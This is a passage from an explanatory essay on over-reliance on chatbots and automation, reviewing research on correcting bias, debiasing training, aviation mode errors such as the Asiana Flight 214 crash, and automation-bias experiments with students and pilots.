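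Looking at past behaviour seems to help. In research that Pronin cites, students were too optimistic about when they would finish projects such as an honours thesis, because they thought about how hard they intended to work. They predicted other students' finishing times more accurately. Their predictions about themselves improved when the researchers told them to focus on how such projects had gone before. Similarly, a chatbot user could use her browser history to count how many of last week's answers she checked.

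### What it takes to correct an influence

Someone who suspects that an AI answer has swayed her needs more than that suspicion to correct her judgement. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke wrote that to undo an unwanted influence, a person must notice it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust her judgement accordingly.

Suppose a tenant's landlord wants to keep part of her deposit to pay for repainting. She asks a chatbot, which answers that landlords may do this whenever the walls are marked. This is wrong where she lives, because the law there makes landlords pay for ordinary wear.

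The tenant first has to notice that the answer has influenced her more than it should. In the kind of case Wilson and Brekke had in mind, an interviewer might worry that an applicant's race has affected her impression of him, when she wants it to have no influence at all. But the tenant opened the chatbot because she wanted it to influence her, so she can't treat the influence itself as a warning sign. Her mistake was accepting the answer without good grounds, which may feel no different from accepting it with good grounds.

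Someone who notices that she is relying too much on a chatbot's answer may not want to do anything about it. Checking takes time, chatbots are often right, and she may be relieved to have the matter settled. She may also believe that people in general trust chatbots too much but that she read this answer critically. If little money is at stake, not checking might even be sensible.

To correct her judgement, the tenant would also need to know how the answer changed it. She can easily tell that it made her more willing to pay, but to know how much more, she would have to know what she would have concluded without the chatbot. Memory can be unreliable here. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which participants wrote essays against their own views and moved towards the position they defended. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier,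 participants reported their new opinion as the old one. The tenant may likewise come to believe that she always thought she would have to pay.

How much she should correct also depends on whether the chatbot is right. If it is, she should not correct at all. If she decides to believe every chatbot answer a little less, as the woman in the worked example did after her course, she will reject good answers along with bad ones.

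The last requirement is being able to adjust. The tenant can't unread the chatbot's answer, and if she knows no tenancy law, she has nothing to replace it with. But she can look up the law, and then she no longer needs to estimate how much the chatbot swayed her, which is the most difficult part of the correction. The interviewer is worse off because she can't look up what she would have thought of the same applicant if he were of another race. Checking can replace the estimate for questions of fact, but not when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband.

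Attempts to make people aware of biases have had mixed results, which may be because noticing a bias isn't enough to correct it. Wilson and Brekke, quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), report that awareness eliminated the unwanted influence in some studies, while in others people adjusted too little. Telling people about an influence helps them notice it, but they may still misjudge its size.

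### Fluent answers and the feeling of understanding

Fluency, the ease with which a text reads, makes over-reliance harder to notice. When a paragraph reads easily, the reader is right to feel that she understands what it asserts, but she can easily mistake this for a feeling that she understands the subject or that the assertion is true. This mistake does less harm with human writers, because somebody who can write three clear paragraphs about tenancy law has usually studied it, whereas chatbots write just as clearly about rules that don't exist.

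In an experiment with 301 participants, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI system's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025). Koch (2026) cites this experiment in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, and suggests that long, fluent explanations also make readers think more highly of their own understanding. That is plausible, but confidence in an AI's answer is different from confidence in one's own understanding.

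In a more relevant experiment from Koch's review, by Li and colleagues (2025), people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that the AI system expressed. Those who had worked with a system that expressed high confidence remained more confident after it was gone. Immediate feedback reduced the effect but didn't remove it. This matters because people presumably decide what to check based on how certain they feel. If the tenant feels sure about the repainting, she won't look up the law. But some of her certainty may have come from the chatbot's tone, and that part isn't independent evidence that the chatbot is right.

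She could test her understanding by closing the chat and trying to explain the rule to a friend. If she can't, she had only followed the text, but even if she can, she may have learned a false rule. Koch cites work by von Zahn and colleagues (2025) in which explanations improved people's metacognition when they made it easy to see how the person's reasoning differed from the system's. That kind of explanation helps her compare the system's reasoning with her own, rather than just agree with it because it is fluent.

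### Does judging an answer take the same knowledge as producing it?

Justin Kruger and David Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that people need the same skills to do a task well as to recognise whether they have done it well. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write ungrammatical sentences and fail to see what is wrong with them. In their studies of logic, grammar and humour, as Koch summarises them, poor performers greatly overestimated how they compared with others, while strong performers slightly underestimated it.

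The argument also applies to AI. People tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, where they are least able to judge the reply. If the argument is right, people should find it hardest to notice over-reliance where AI is most useful to them.

Critics of the result have pointed out that much of the pattern can arise statistically, without any difference in self-knowledge. Suppose 100 people take a test and each guesses that they did better than 65% of the others. The bottom 25 actually did better than about 12% on average, so they overestimate themselves by about 53 points. The top 25 did better than about 87%, so they underestimate themselves by about 22. The best performers knew no more about themselves than the worst, since everyone made the same guess, but the results make it look as if ignorant people fail to see their ignorance.

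Luck adds to the effect. An average performer who has a bad day will land in the bottom group, where his accurate opinion of his ability counts as an overestimate. Researchers can reduce this problem by sorting people into groups with one test and comparing their estimates with their results on another. To show that weak performers really have less insight, researchers would also need to find that these people's estimates are less closely related to their results than other people's are, or that they are worse at spotting their own wrong answers.

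Fernandes and colleagues found that the pattern flattened or disappeared among people using ChatGPT. Koch takes this as a sign that even weak performers draw confidence from good output. Scores obtained with ChatGPT may also be a poor measure of a person's own skill, which could explain the result.

The criticism weakens the evidence that unskilled people are especially blind to their own mistakes, but it doesn't refute the argument that judging an answer takes knowledge. That argument is clearly true of some answers, since a person who speaks no Japanese can't tell whether a chatbot's letter in Japanese is polite. But other answers, like the one to the bat-and-ball puzzle, are much easier to check than to produce. The argument also concerns only errors in the answer. The person sending the letter can know that nobody has read it over for her, even if she speaks no Japanese.

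### Has training overcome other biases?

Psychologists have tried for decades to train people out of biases, with modest success at first. Courses often helped only with problems like those they taught. One explanation was that people learn to recognise a bias when prompted but forget about it in ordinary life, where nothing reminds them. A chatbot user who has taken a course on over-reliance likewise has little to remind them of it a month later.

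*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reported much better results from a single session. Its first experiment, funded by a research agency of the US intelligence services, targeted three biases: the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behaviour by their character when the situation explains it better). Of the 243 people who completed the session, 83 watched a 30-minute video that explained the biases and how to counter them. The other 160 spent about an hour playing a computer game in which they searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tend to bring out these biases.

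After each level of the game, players estimated how biased they had been and then learned how biased they had actually been. This comparison is unusually close to training in self-detection. Players also got practice problems with immediate feedback.

Everyone took tests before and straight after the session, and the 196 who returned eight weeks later took tests again. The table shows the improvements, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

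| Improvement since before training | Game, same day | Game, 8 weeks | Video, same day | Video, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Knowledge about the biases | 1.05 | 0.52 | 1.69 | 0.69 |

Both the biases and the blind spot shrank. The last row shows that, straight after the session, people who had watched the video were better than the players at recognising the biases and telling them apart, but the players had become less biased. A quiz about over-reliance at the end of a course could therefore give a misleading picture of how well the course works.

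The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from taking similar tests three times. The game taught only three of the six forms of confirmation bias in the tests, yet after eight weeks players had improved by 0.65 standard deviations on the untaught forms and 0.24 on the taught ones. Morewedge and colleagues read the first figure as evidence that the training generalised, but it is odd that players improved more on the forms they weren't taught. An untrained group would have helped to explain this. The blind-spot scores are also open to doubt, because people hear during the training that they are more biased than they think and then rate their own bias in the test. The game's advantage over the video is better established, because the researchers assigned people to the two at random, though the game also took twice as long.

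Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the same game changed a decision that people didn't connect with the game. Business students at HEC Paris played it in a computer laboratory and solved a business case in one of their regular classes, either before or after playing. The case, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, put each student in charge of a car-racing team that had to race or withdraw on a cold day. One chart showed engine failures at various temperatures, and another showed races without failures. Students had to compare the two to see that the engine was almost certain to fail.

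Of the 108 students who had not yet had the training, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The journal's online abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives this as a reduction of about 19% (the PDF gives 29%, which doesn't fit these rates). The 13-point difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 24 points. Most of the trained students still made the worse choice.

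Students picked their own training dates, so the more careful ones may have signed up earlier. Trained students did score slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking, possibly because of the game itself. Sellier and colleagues found the same effect after adjusting for these scores, and when they compared only the 94 students who played within three days before or after the case (48.0% versus 72.7%).

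Withdrawing was the right choice in this case, so training that merely made students more cautious would have looked just as successful. The trained students were less confident in their decisions, whichever choice they made. Their written justifications count somewhat against caution as the explanation, since they suggest the improvement came from testing the evidence less one-sidedly. A second case in which racing was the right choice would have shown whether the students had become better at telling when to race and when to withdraw.

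The blind spot shrank here too. The 225 students who completed this measure were scored on a scale where zero means seeing oneself as no less biased than others. Untrained students scored 1.27 and trained students scored 0.88. The training reduced both the bias and the blind spot but did not eliminate either.

Pronin also describes a much shorter lesson, tested by Pronin and Kugler (2007). Students read an article, supposedly from the journal *Science*, about how unconscious influences shape judgement and why introspection fails to reveal them. A control group read an unrelated article. In what they thought was a separate study, the students then rated how susceptible they were to various biases compared with their classmates. The control group showed a blind spot, rating themselves as less susceptible than their classmates, but the students who had read about introspection did not.

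This removed the blind spot, but Pronin reports only the students' ratings of themselves. Those ratings don't show whether the students' judgements became any less biased, or whether the students got any better at recognising when bias misled them.

Pronin still thinks the lesson could help, because someone who knows that she wouldn't feel a bias can take precautions without waiting to feel it. Orchestras that audition musicians behind a curtain don't need judges who can sense their own prejudice. Similarly, a person could decide to check everything a chatbot tells her about medicines, however sure she feels.

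Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) write in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* that such training is of practical use only if its effects last and carry over to other settings. There is some evidence that the game meets both conditions. Its effects on the tests lasted at least eight weeks, and in Paris the 57 students who had played more than six weeks before the case did not do reliably worse than those who had played within the previous 11 days. However, this evidence covers only one game and one business decision.

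Tangen, Saeri and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials of debiasing training in education, with 10,941 participants, and found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations over control groups. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen trained person would show less bias than a randomly chosen untrained person about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if training had no effect. Most figures in the table above are larger, but they compare people with their own earlier scores, so they may include gains those people would have made without training.

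Greater awareness doesn't guarantee better decisions either. CREST's *What reduces implicit bias in high stakes professional judgement* synthesized 38 studies in workplaces, courts, hospitals and schools. It found that anti-bias training can increase awareness or change the beliefs people report without consistently making their decisions fairer.

Neither Morewedge and colleagues nor Sellier and colleagues tested whether trained people could identify which of their judgements had gone wrong. About 107 of the trained students in Paris still chose to race, and nobody asked them, before revealing the right answer, whether they had looked seriously for evidence against their choice.

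## What did aviation learn about automation surprise and lost awareness?

Aviation researchers learned that experienced pilots can misunderstand their automation for years without knowing it. Pilots often discover the misunderstanding only when the aircraft does something they didn't expect, which researchers call an automation surprise.

Such surprises drew attention in the 1980s, as airlines began to fly aircraft with "glass cockpits", where screens replaced most of the dials and a computer could fly almost the whole route. Earl Wiener, who studied these cockpits, joked that their pilots mostly asked what the computer was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. In a recent article on aviation safety, Barshi writes that people still struggle to supervise automation.

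### How a mode error unfolds

A mode is a setting that changes what a machine does with the same input. Someone who types a password with caps lock on makes a mode error, because the keystrokes are right for one mode but the keyboard is in another.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a cockpit panel where pilots enter either an angle or a rate of descent on the same display. Suppose a pilot wants to descend at an angle of 2.5 degrees, which at 140 knots means losing about 620 feet a minute. He dials in the number, but the panel is set to rates, so the computer aims for 2,500 feet a minute, four times as fast. The two entries look almost the same, so he would have to read the mode label to tell them apart, and he has little reason to check because he knows what he meant to enter. He discovers that the mode was wrong from the start when the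 aircraft drops much faster than he expected.

According to Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies pilots' awareness, the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg may have happened because the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute instead of 3.3 degrees.

A pilot who is wrong about which mode the automation is in feels just as he would if he were right, so he has no doubts to ignore until the aircraft drops.

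Pilots can also lose track of the mode without entering anything wrong. If a pilot asks for too steep a climb, the computer may switch modes by itself to keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. And a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. One crew told Sarter and Woods that they had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control had them level off at 29,000, and they never changed the cruising altitude in the computer. This made no difference until the descent should have begun. Then the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. When the pilots worked out what was wrong and started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

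### What pilots didn't know they didn't know

To collect such stories, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Pilots with complaints may have been more likely to reply, so these figures could be too high for pilots in general. Still, many pilots knew about some of the gaps in their knowledge.

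To look for gaps that pilots didn't know about, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots make an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Six were just finishing their training on the aircraft, and the other 14 had about 1,000 hours each in glass cockpits. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route.

The pilots did much worse when something unusual came up. Before takeoff, they had to describe how they would stop the aircraft if something went wrong at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the pilot has to disconnect the automatic throttle, or it will push the throttles forward again after he pulls them back. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step. Three of them realised their mistake as soon as someone asked about the automatic throttle, so they had the knowledge but had not used it. Of the four who got it right, one thought he was just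 following standard procedure and didn't know why the step mattered.

Later, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The guidance symbols disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at, yet some of them took several minutes to notice. Noticing that something has gone missing seems to be much harder than noticing a warning light.

Afterwards one pilot remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggest that such gaps go unnoticed because pilots get by with a few methods they know well, so they rarely run into the parts of the system they misunderstand. They also suggest that the situations that would expose a mistake are uncommon, and that the displays don't make it easy to see what the automation is doing.

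Sarter and Woods also think that pilots were overconfident, since they had more trouble in the simulator than the survey answers would suggest. This is weak evidence, because the survey and the simulator involved different pilots, and the researchers had picked situations that they expected to cause trouble. A pilot could rightly believe that he understands nearly all of the system and still fail a test of its hardest parts.

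### The crash of Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) describes a mode error that the crew discovered too late.

The pilot flying was an experienced captain still in training on the 777. The aircraft was too high, so he selected a mode he expected to bring it down faster. In this mode, the aircraft heads for the altitude the crew has set on the panel, which was 3,000 feet, according to AINonline's *Asiana 214*. The aircraft was already below that, so it began to climb.

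When the pilot noticed the climb, he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which switched the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, where it no longer controls airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The pilot had corrected the unexpected climb, but he still misunderstood how the automation worked, and his correction caused a more dangerous problem that at first had no obvious effect.

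The crew nearly undid the mistake by accident. If both instruments known as flight directors had been off at the same time, the automatic throttle would have started controlling the speed again. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of turning both off and then one back on, but this crew followed it only loosely and never had both off at once. NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides by one of the investigators, notes that Boeing's manuals for the 777 didn't mention that turning both off would have this effect on the throttle.

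At 500 feet, the airspeed was on target at 137 knots, but it was falling. A pilot who only glanced at it then would have been reassured. The engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700. Under the airline's rules, either of these should have led the crew to abandon the landing. At about 200 feet, the crew realised that they were too low and too slow. At 90 feet, with the airspeed down to 110 knots, the pilot monitoring called out "speed" and added power, but the aircraft could no longer climb away.

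The NTSB blamed the mode error, the crew's handling of the descent and their poor monitoring of airspeed. It also listed fatigue, gaps in training and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing and Asiana had not explained well enough. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) quoted the board's acting chairman, who said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted". The crew failed to check on a job they apparently thought the computer was doing, which is different from accepting a false statement from it. The aircraft's low-speed warning came too late to help because Boeing had designed it for cruising, not for landing.

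### Three levels of awareness

Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and foreseeing what will happen next. The pilots of Flight 214 needed to see the word HOLD and the falling airspeed, understand that nothing was maintaining the speed, and foresee that the aircraft would soon be too slow to reach the runway.

These levels help explain why "pay more attention" can be poor advice. The pilot flying misunderstood how the automatic throttle worked, so he might have read the word HOLD and still thought everything was fine.

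Automation can weaken awareness even in people who are watching it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the "out-of-the-loop performance problem", in which people supervising automation struggle to take over when it fails. Participants did a navigation task with advice from an expert system, an early form of AI, which the researchers then made fail. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with poorer situation awareness, and how much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept.

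Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including complacency and poor feedback. They concluded that the main cause was probably the shift from working things out to passively taking in results. If so, a person can follow everything an automated system does and still understand the situation less well than if she had done part of the work.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. With good automation, a pilot who has lost track of what is happening may still land safely, and he will then have little reason to suspect it.

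### Can pilots rate their own awareness?

Researchers have two main ways of measuring pilots' situation awareness. One is to ask pilots to rate their own awareness. The other is to stop a simulated flight at a random moment, blank the displays, ask questions such as what altitude the aircraft is at or which mode is active, and compare the answers with what was actually happening.

*The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*, a meta-analysis (Endsley, 2020), found that people's ratings of their own awareness don't agree well with their test results. This suggests that pilots can't reliably tell when they have lost awareness. A pilot who has missed a mode change can't take it into account when he rates his awareness. Chatbot users have the same problem when they rate how careful they were, because they don't know about the errors they missed.

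But some of the divergence may have other causes. A widely used rating scale, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, also asks how demanding the situation is and how much attention the pilot has to spare, so it doesn't measure quite what the test does. The test has flaws too. A pilot may forget a number he could have found instantly on the display, and a test with few questions gives a rough score, which weakens any correlation. Sarter and Woods add that stopping the flight to ask about something draws the pilot's attention to it, which can change the awareness researchers are trying to measure.

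They are also sceptical of self-ratings, because they think people often don't recognise their own misjudgements until they watch a video of what they did alongside a replay of what was really happening. They consider ratings useful mainly when combined with another measure, to find out how well people's sense of their awareness matches their actual awareness.

### Breaking one's own rule

Pilots can also know a good rule for checking automation, break it, and apparently not notice. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system gave a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without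 other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

False memories may explain how they could hold both positions. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found that professional pilots in glass-cockpit simulations tended to "remember" seeing signs they had expected but that had not been there. A pilot who remembers a second sign of fire will believe that he followed his rule, and if asked afterwards whether he checked, he will sincerely give the wrong answer.

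### An experiment with students

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) found that students who had just met an automated system over-relied on it in a similar way to pilots, without the pilots' years of using equipment that nearly always works. They had 80 undergraduates use a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. The students had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on the map.

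Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, the aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction in another six cases.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
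| Events missed, out of the 6 the aid didn't announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses in total, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The first two rows show the omission and commission errors that made the experiment well known, but students still did better overall with the aid. They got about 11 events right that they would have missed without it, and missed about six that they would otherwise have got right. Someone who always followed the aid would have scored 88, and the students scored less than a point higher, even though they had perfectly reliable gauges. They caught nearly half of the aid's 12 errors but made mistakes on about five of the events it had handled correctly.

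Following the aid may have been reasonable, since the joystick needed constant attention and students had little to lose by making a mistake. But if they had saved their attention for the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than students without the aid, and they did not.

They followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they didn't trust it very much. On average, they thought about 82% of its instructions had been right, when the real figure was 94%. A course that convinced them the aid was unreliable would have told them something they already believed too strongly.

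The students' answers after the session also suggest some self-knowledge. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" had followed more of its wrong instructions (r = 0.66). The correlation is stronger than the 0.355 that Pitts and colleagues found among programming students, but with only 39 students, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. A student who says she handed over responsibility may not think she relied on the aid too much. Mosier and colleagues found a related pattern among pilots: those who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

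### What carries over to chatbots

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the idea of automation bias to AI systems, and several lessons from the cockpit seem to fit chatbots. Chatbot users can make a kind of mode error, because many chatbots look up some answers on the web and produce others from what the model learned in training. A traveller who asks about visas may assume that the chatbot has looked up the current rules. If it hasn't, the only sign may be a missing link to a source, which she would have to notice, just as the pilots had to notice that their guidance symbols were gone.

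The out-of-the-loop problem probably applies to chatbots too. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a report has read the argument but hasn't worked it out herself, so she may struggle when a colleague asks why the report leaves out an obvious objection.

An important difference from using a chatbot is that pilots eventually discover their mistakes, since an aircraft flying too slowly will sink whatever the crew believes. Mark Pollard was likewise bound to find out at the airport that his visa answer was wrong. But a person who reads a wrong explanation of why a war began, or puts an invented sales figure into a report that nobody checks, may never find out. Undiscovered mistakes also distort what she learns from experience. If 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong and she discovers only two of them, she will think that it is right 98% of the time and that she is rarely fooled.

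Errors in the cockpit are also easier to understand than a chatbot's. On Flight 214, the automatic throttle worked as Boeing had designed it, and a pilot who knew the system thoroughly could have predicted what it did. A chatbot user can't look up in a manual which of her questions will get a false answer. Pilots also have independent instruments in front of them, while she usually has to leave the chat to check anything.

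Airlines select pilots, drill them and test them repeatedly. Flight 214 had three pilots in the cockpit and a rule for when to abandon a landing. Most chatbot users have had no training and work alone. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency among experts as well as beginners, so ordinary users are probably not much better than pilots at monitoring a system that usually works.

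Chatbot users, however, have more time to catch a mistake. The crew of Flight 214 had only seconds left when they realised they were flying too slowly, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a visa a month before her trip can check the answer any day before she leaves.

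## Did training help pilots and other operators?

Training helped in some experiments, but mostly against the kind of error people had learned about or met in practice. The published conclusions seem to conflict. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". A later paper on personnel selection says people did better when they were told about the bias and urged to verify. The original experiments, which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues ran with NASA, partly support both claims.

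### A lesson about automation bias

In one of these experiments, Skitka had 144 students do much the same joystick-and-gauges task as in her experiment on missed events and wrong instructions. Forty-eight worked alone and 96 in pairs, as pilot and co-pilot. The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Students got one of three briefings. Some were told they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and others were told they must check every instruction. A third group was told they must check every instruction because people tend to rely too much on such aids, which leads to omission and commission errors. They also learned what these errors are and how to prevent them.

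| Briefing | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 (64%) |
| You must check | 3.31 (55%) |
| You must check, and here is why | 2.59 (43%) |

Students who heard the explanation followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those who were only told that they could check. With 32 people per briefing, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1 errors out of six. Skitka also reports that the explanation worked better than just ordering students to check, but this is less certain because students varied so much that a gap of 0.72 errors could easily be due to chance.

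Students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events on average. The explanation did not reliably reduce these omission errors, and neither did any other briefing, even though one had told students to watch the gauges when the aid was silent. This may be because a wrong instruction appears on the screen, where seeing it can remind a student to check the gauge before pressing the button. When the aid misses an event, nothing appears, so the student has to remember to check while she is busy with the joystick.

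Skitka tried two other remedies, and neither reduced either kind of error. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid, right or wrong, so it didn't help them tell which ones needed checking. They may have soon stopped noticing it. The other remedy was the co-pilot, who shared responsibility for monitoring the gauges but also had multiplication problems to solve. Pairs made about as many errors as students working alone.

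Skitka counted only errors of omission and commission in this experiment, so the results don't show whether the explanation also led students to ignore correct instructions. That seems less likely here than with a chatbot, because students could check an instruction with one look at a gauge.

In 2001, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published a parallel study of professional aircrews, in which neither training about automation bias nor prompts to verify had any effect. The pilots may already have known most of what the training covered, or a short lesson may be too weak to change habits built over thousands of hours.

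The review is therefore right about the aircrews. It is also right about the students if "prevented" means eliminated, because even those who heard the explanation followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Training still reduced the students' commission errors, though a reader could easily take the review to mean that training is useless. The paper on personnel selection is right that people can do better, though the explanation probably helped more than the urging.

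### Does accountability help?

In the simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, placing extra demands on some pilots to account for their performance made no significant difference, though having to answer for mistakes might make people check more. Pilots who felt accountable did make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and it may just mean that careful pilots also feel more responsible.

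Accountability did help students. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Perhaps this worked because the students otherwise had nothing at stake. A professional pilot already answers to an airline and is responsible for passengers, so an experimenter can't add much accountability.

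Accountability probably works like the pay in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment. It gives people a reason to use abilities they already have, but doesn't teach them to recognise when they are relying too much on AI.

### Practice with missed alarms

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology let people experience an aid's failures instead of only describing them. In their experiments, students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, which keeps oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within safe limits. Occasionally a part fails, such as a valve that leaks or sticks. An automated aid then raises an alarm and names the fault, and in most versions it also recommends what to do.

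Students can check the aid's diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stays hidden until the student clicks on it and disappears again after 10 seconds. This lets the researchers record everything a student looked at and compare it with the readings needed to check the diagnosis. This record is much better evidence of checking than a questionnaire.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, report a 2008 experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded for not following the procedure. The students first learned to find and manage faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they practised with a diagnostic aid, after being warned that it could fail and that they should cross-check it.

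During practice, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students and missed two of the ten faults for the others. Students had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done, so the aid's misses were hard to overlook.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, got the next two right, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last. The bottom two rows of the table give the average for all students, because the groups hardly differed.

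| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | 60% | 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 74% | 74% |

Practice with missed alarms made a large difference at the first missed fault. The percentages correspond to 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so two of the 23 seem to be missing, and Bahner and colleagues don't explain why. With so few people, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percentage points.

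By the second missed fault, the students who had only been warned were doing almost as well as the others. They had apparently learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. If so, the practice mainly prevented people's first mistake. That matters a lot when a first mistake can be fatal, but less when it is minor and obvious. Practice would also help people who might never discover their first mistake, as can happen with a chatbot.

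Practice with missed alarms did not seem to help students catch the wrong diagnosis, which about three quarters of each group followed. But this comparison is weakened by the fact that every student had already been through two missed alarms in the test itself, so the groups no longer differed much in their experience. Students' checking during the first nine faults is better evidence, because the aid had not yet failed in the test. Students who had met missed alarms in practice monitored the system more closely while the aid was silent, but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students.

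During the first nine faults, the students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis, compared with 49% for those who later followed it. Someone with the click records could have made a fair guess about who was at risk before the aid gave its wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues didn't ask the students whether they could have made the same guess about themselves.

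Bahner and colleagues think it was partly good that distrust didn't spread from alarms to diagnoses. A student who saw the aid miss two alarms learned something about its alarms but not much about its diagnoses. If he had doubted everything it told him, he might have rejected good advice too. Still, he knew the aid could fail, and he could have checked its diagnoses with a few clicks.

They conclude that training should include failures of every function people rely on. That is feasible for an aid that only raises alarms, makes diagnoses and recommends repairs. A chatbot can fail in many more ways, and someone who has learned to watch for invented citations may still trust its arithmetic.

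### Practice with wrong diagnoses

An earlier Berlin experiment, which Bahner and colleagues describe, used wrong diagnoses in training instead of missed alarms. Students who had experienced these errors during training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they were no more watchful while the aid was silent. The researchers hadn't planned this second analysis, so it is weaker evidence on its own, but it fits well with the experiment on missed alarms. In each case, people became more careful only about the kind of failure they had experienced.

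It is less clear whether the extra checking in the earlier experiment prevented errors. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 5 of 24 participants (21%) followed a wrong diagnosis. That is too few for a useful comparison between groups.

Manzey and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 88 engineering students. The students learned to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test to take part. The researchers told them that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had described the same experiment in *Misuse of automation*, published two years earlier, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

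For half of the students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before giving another wrong diagnosis at the end. For the other half, the first wrong diagnosis came at the end.

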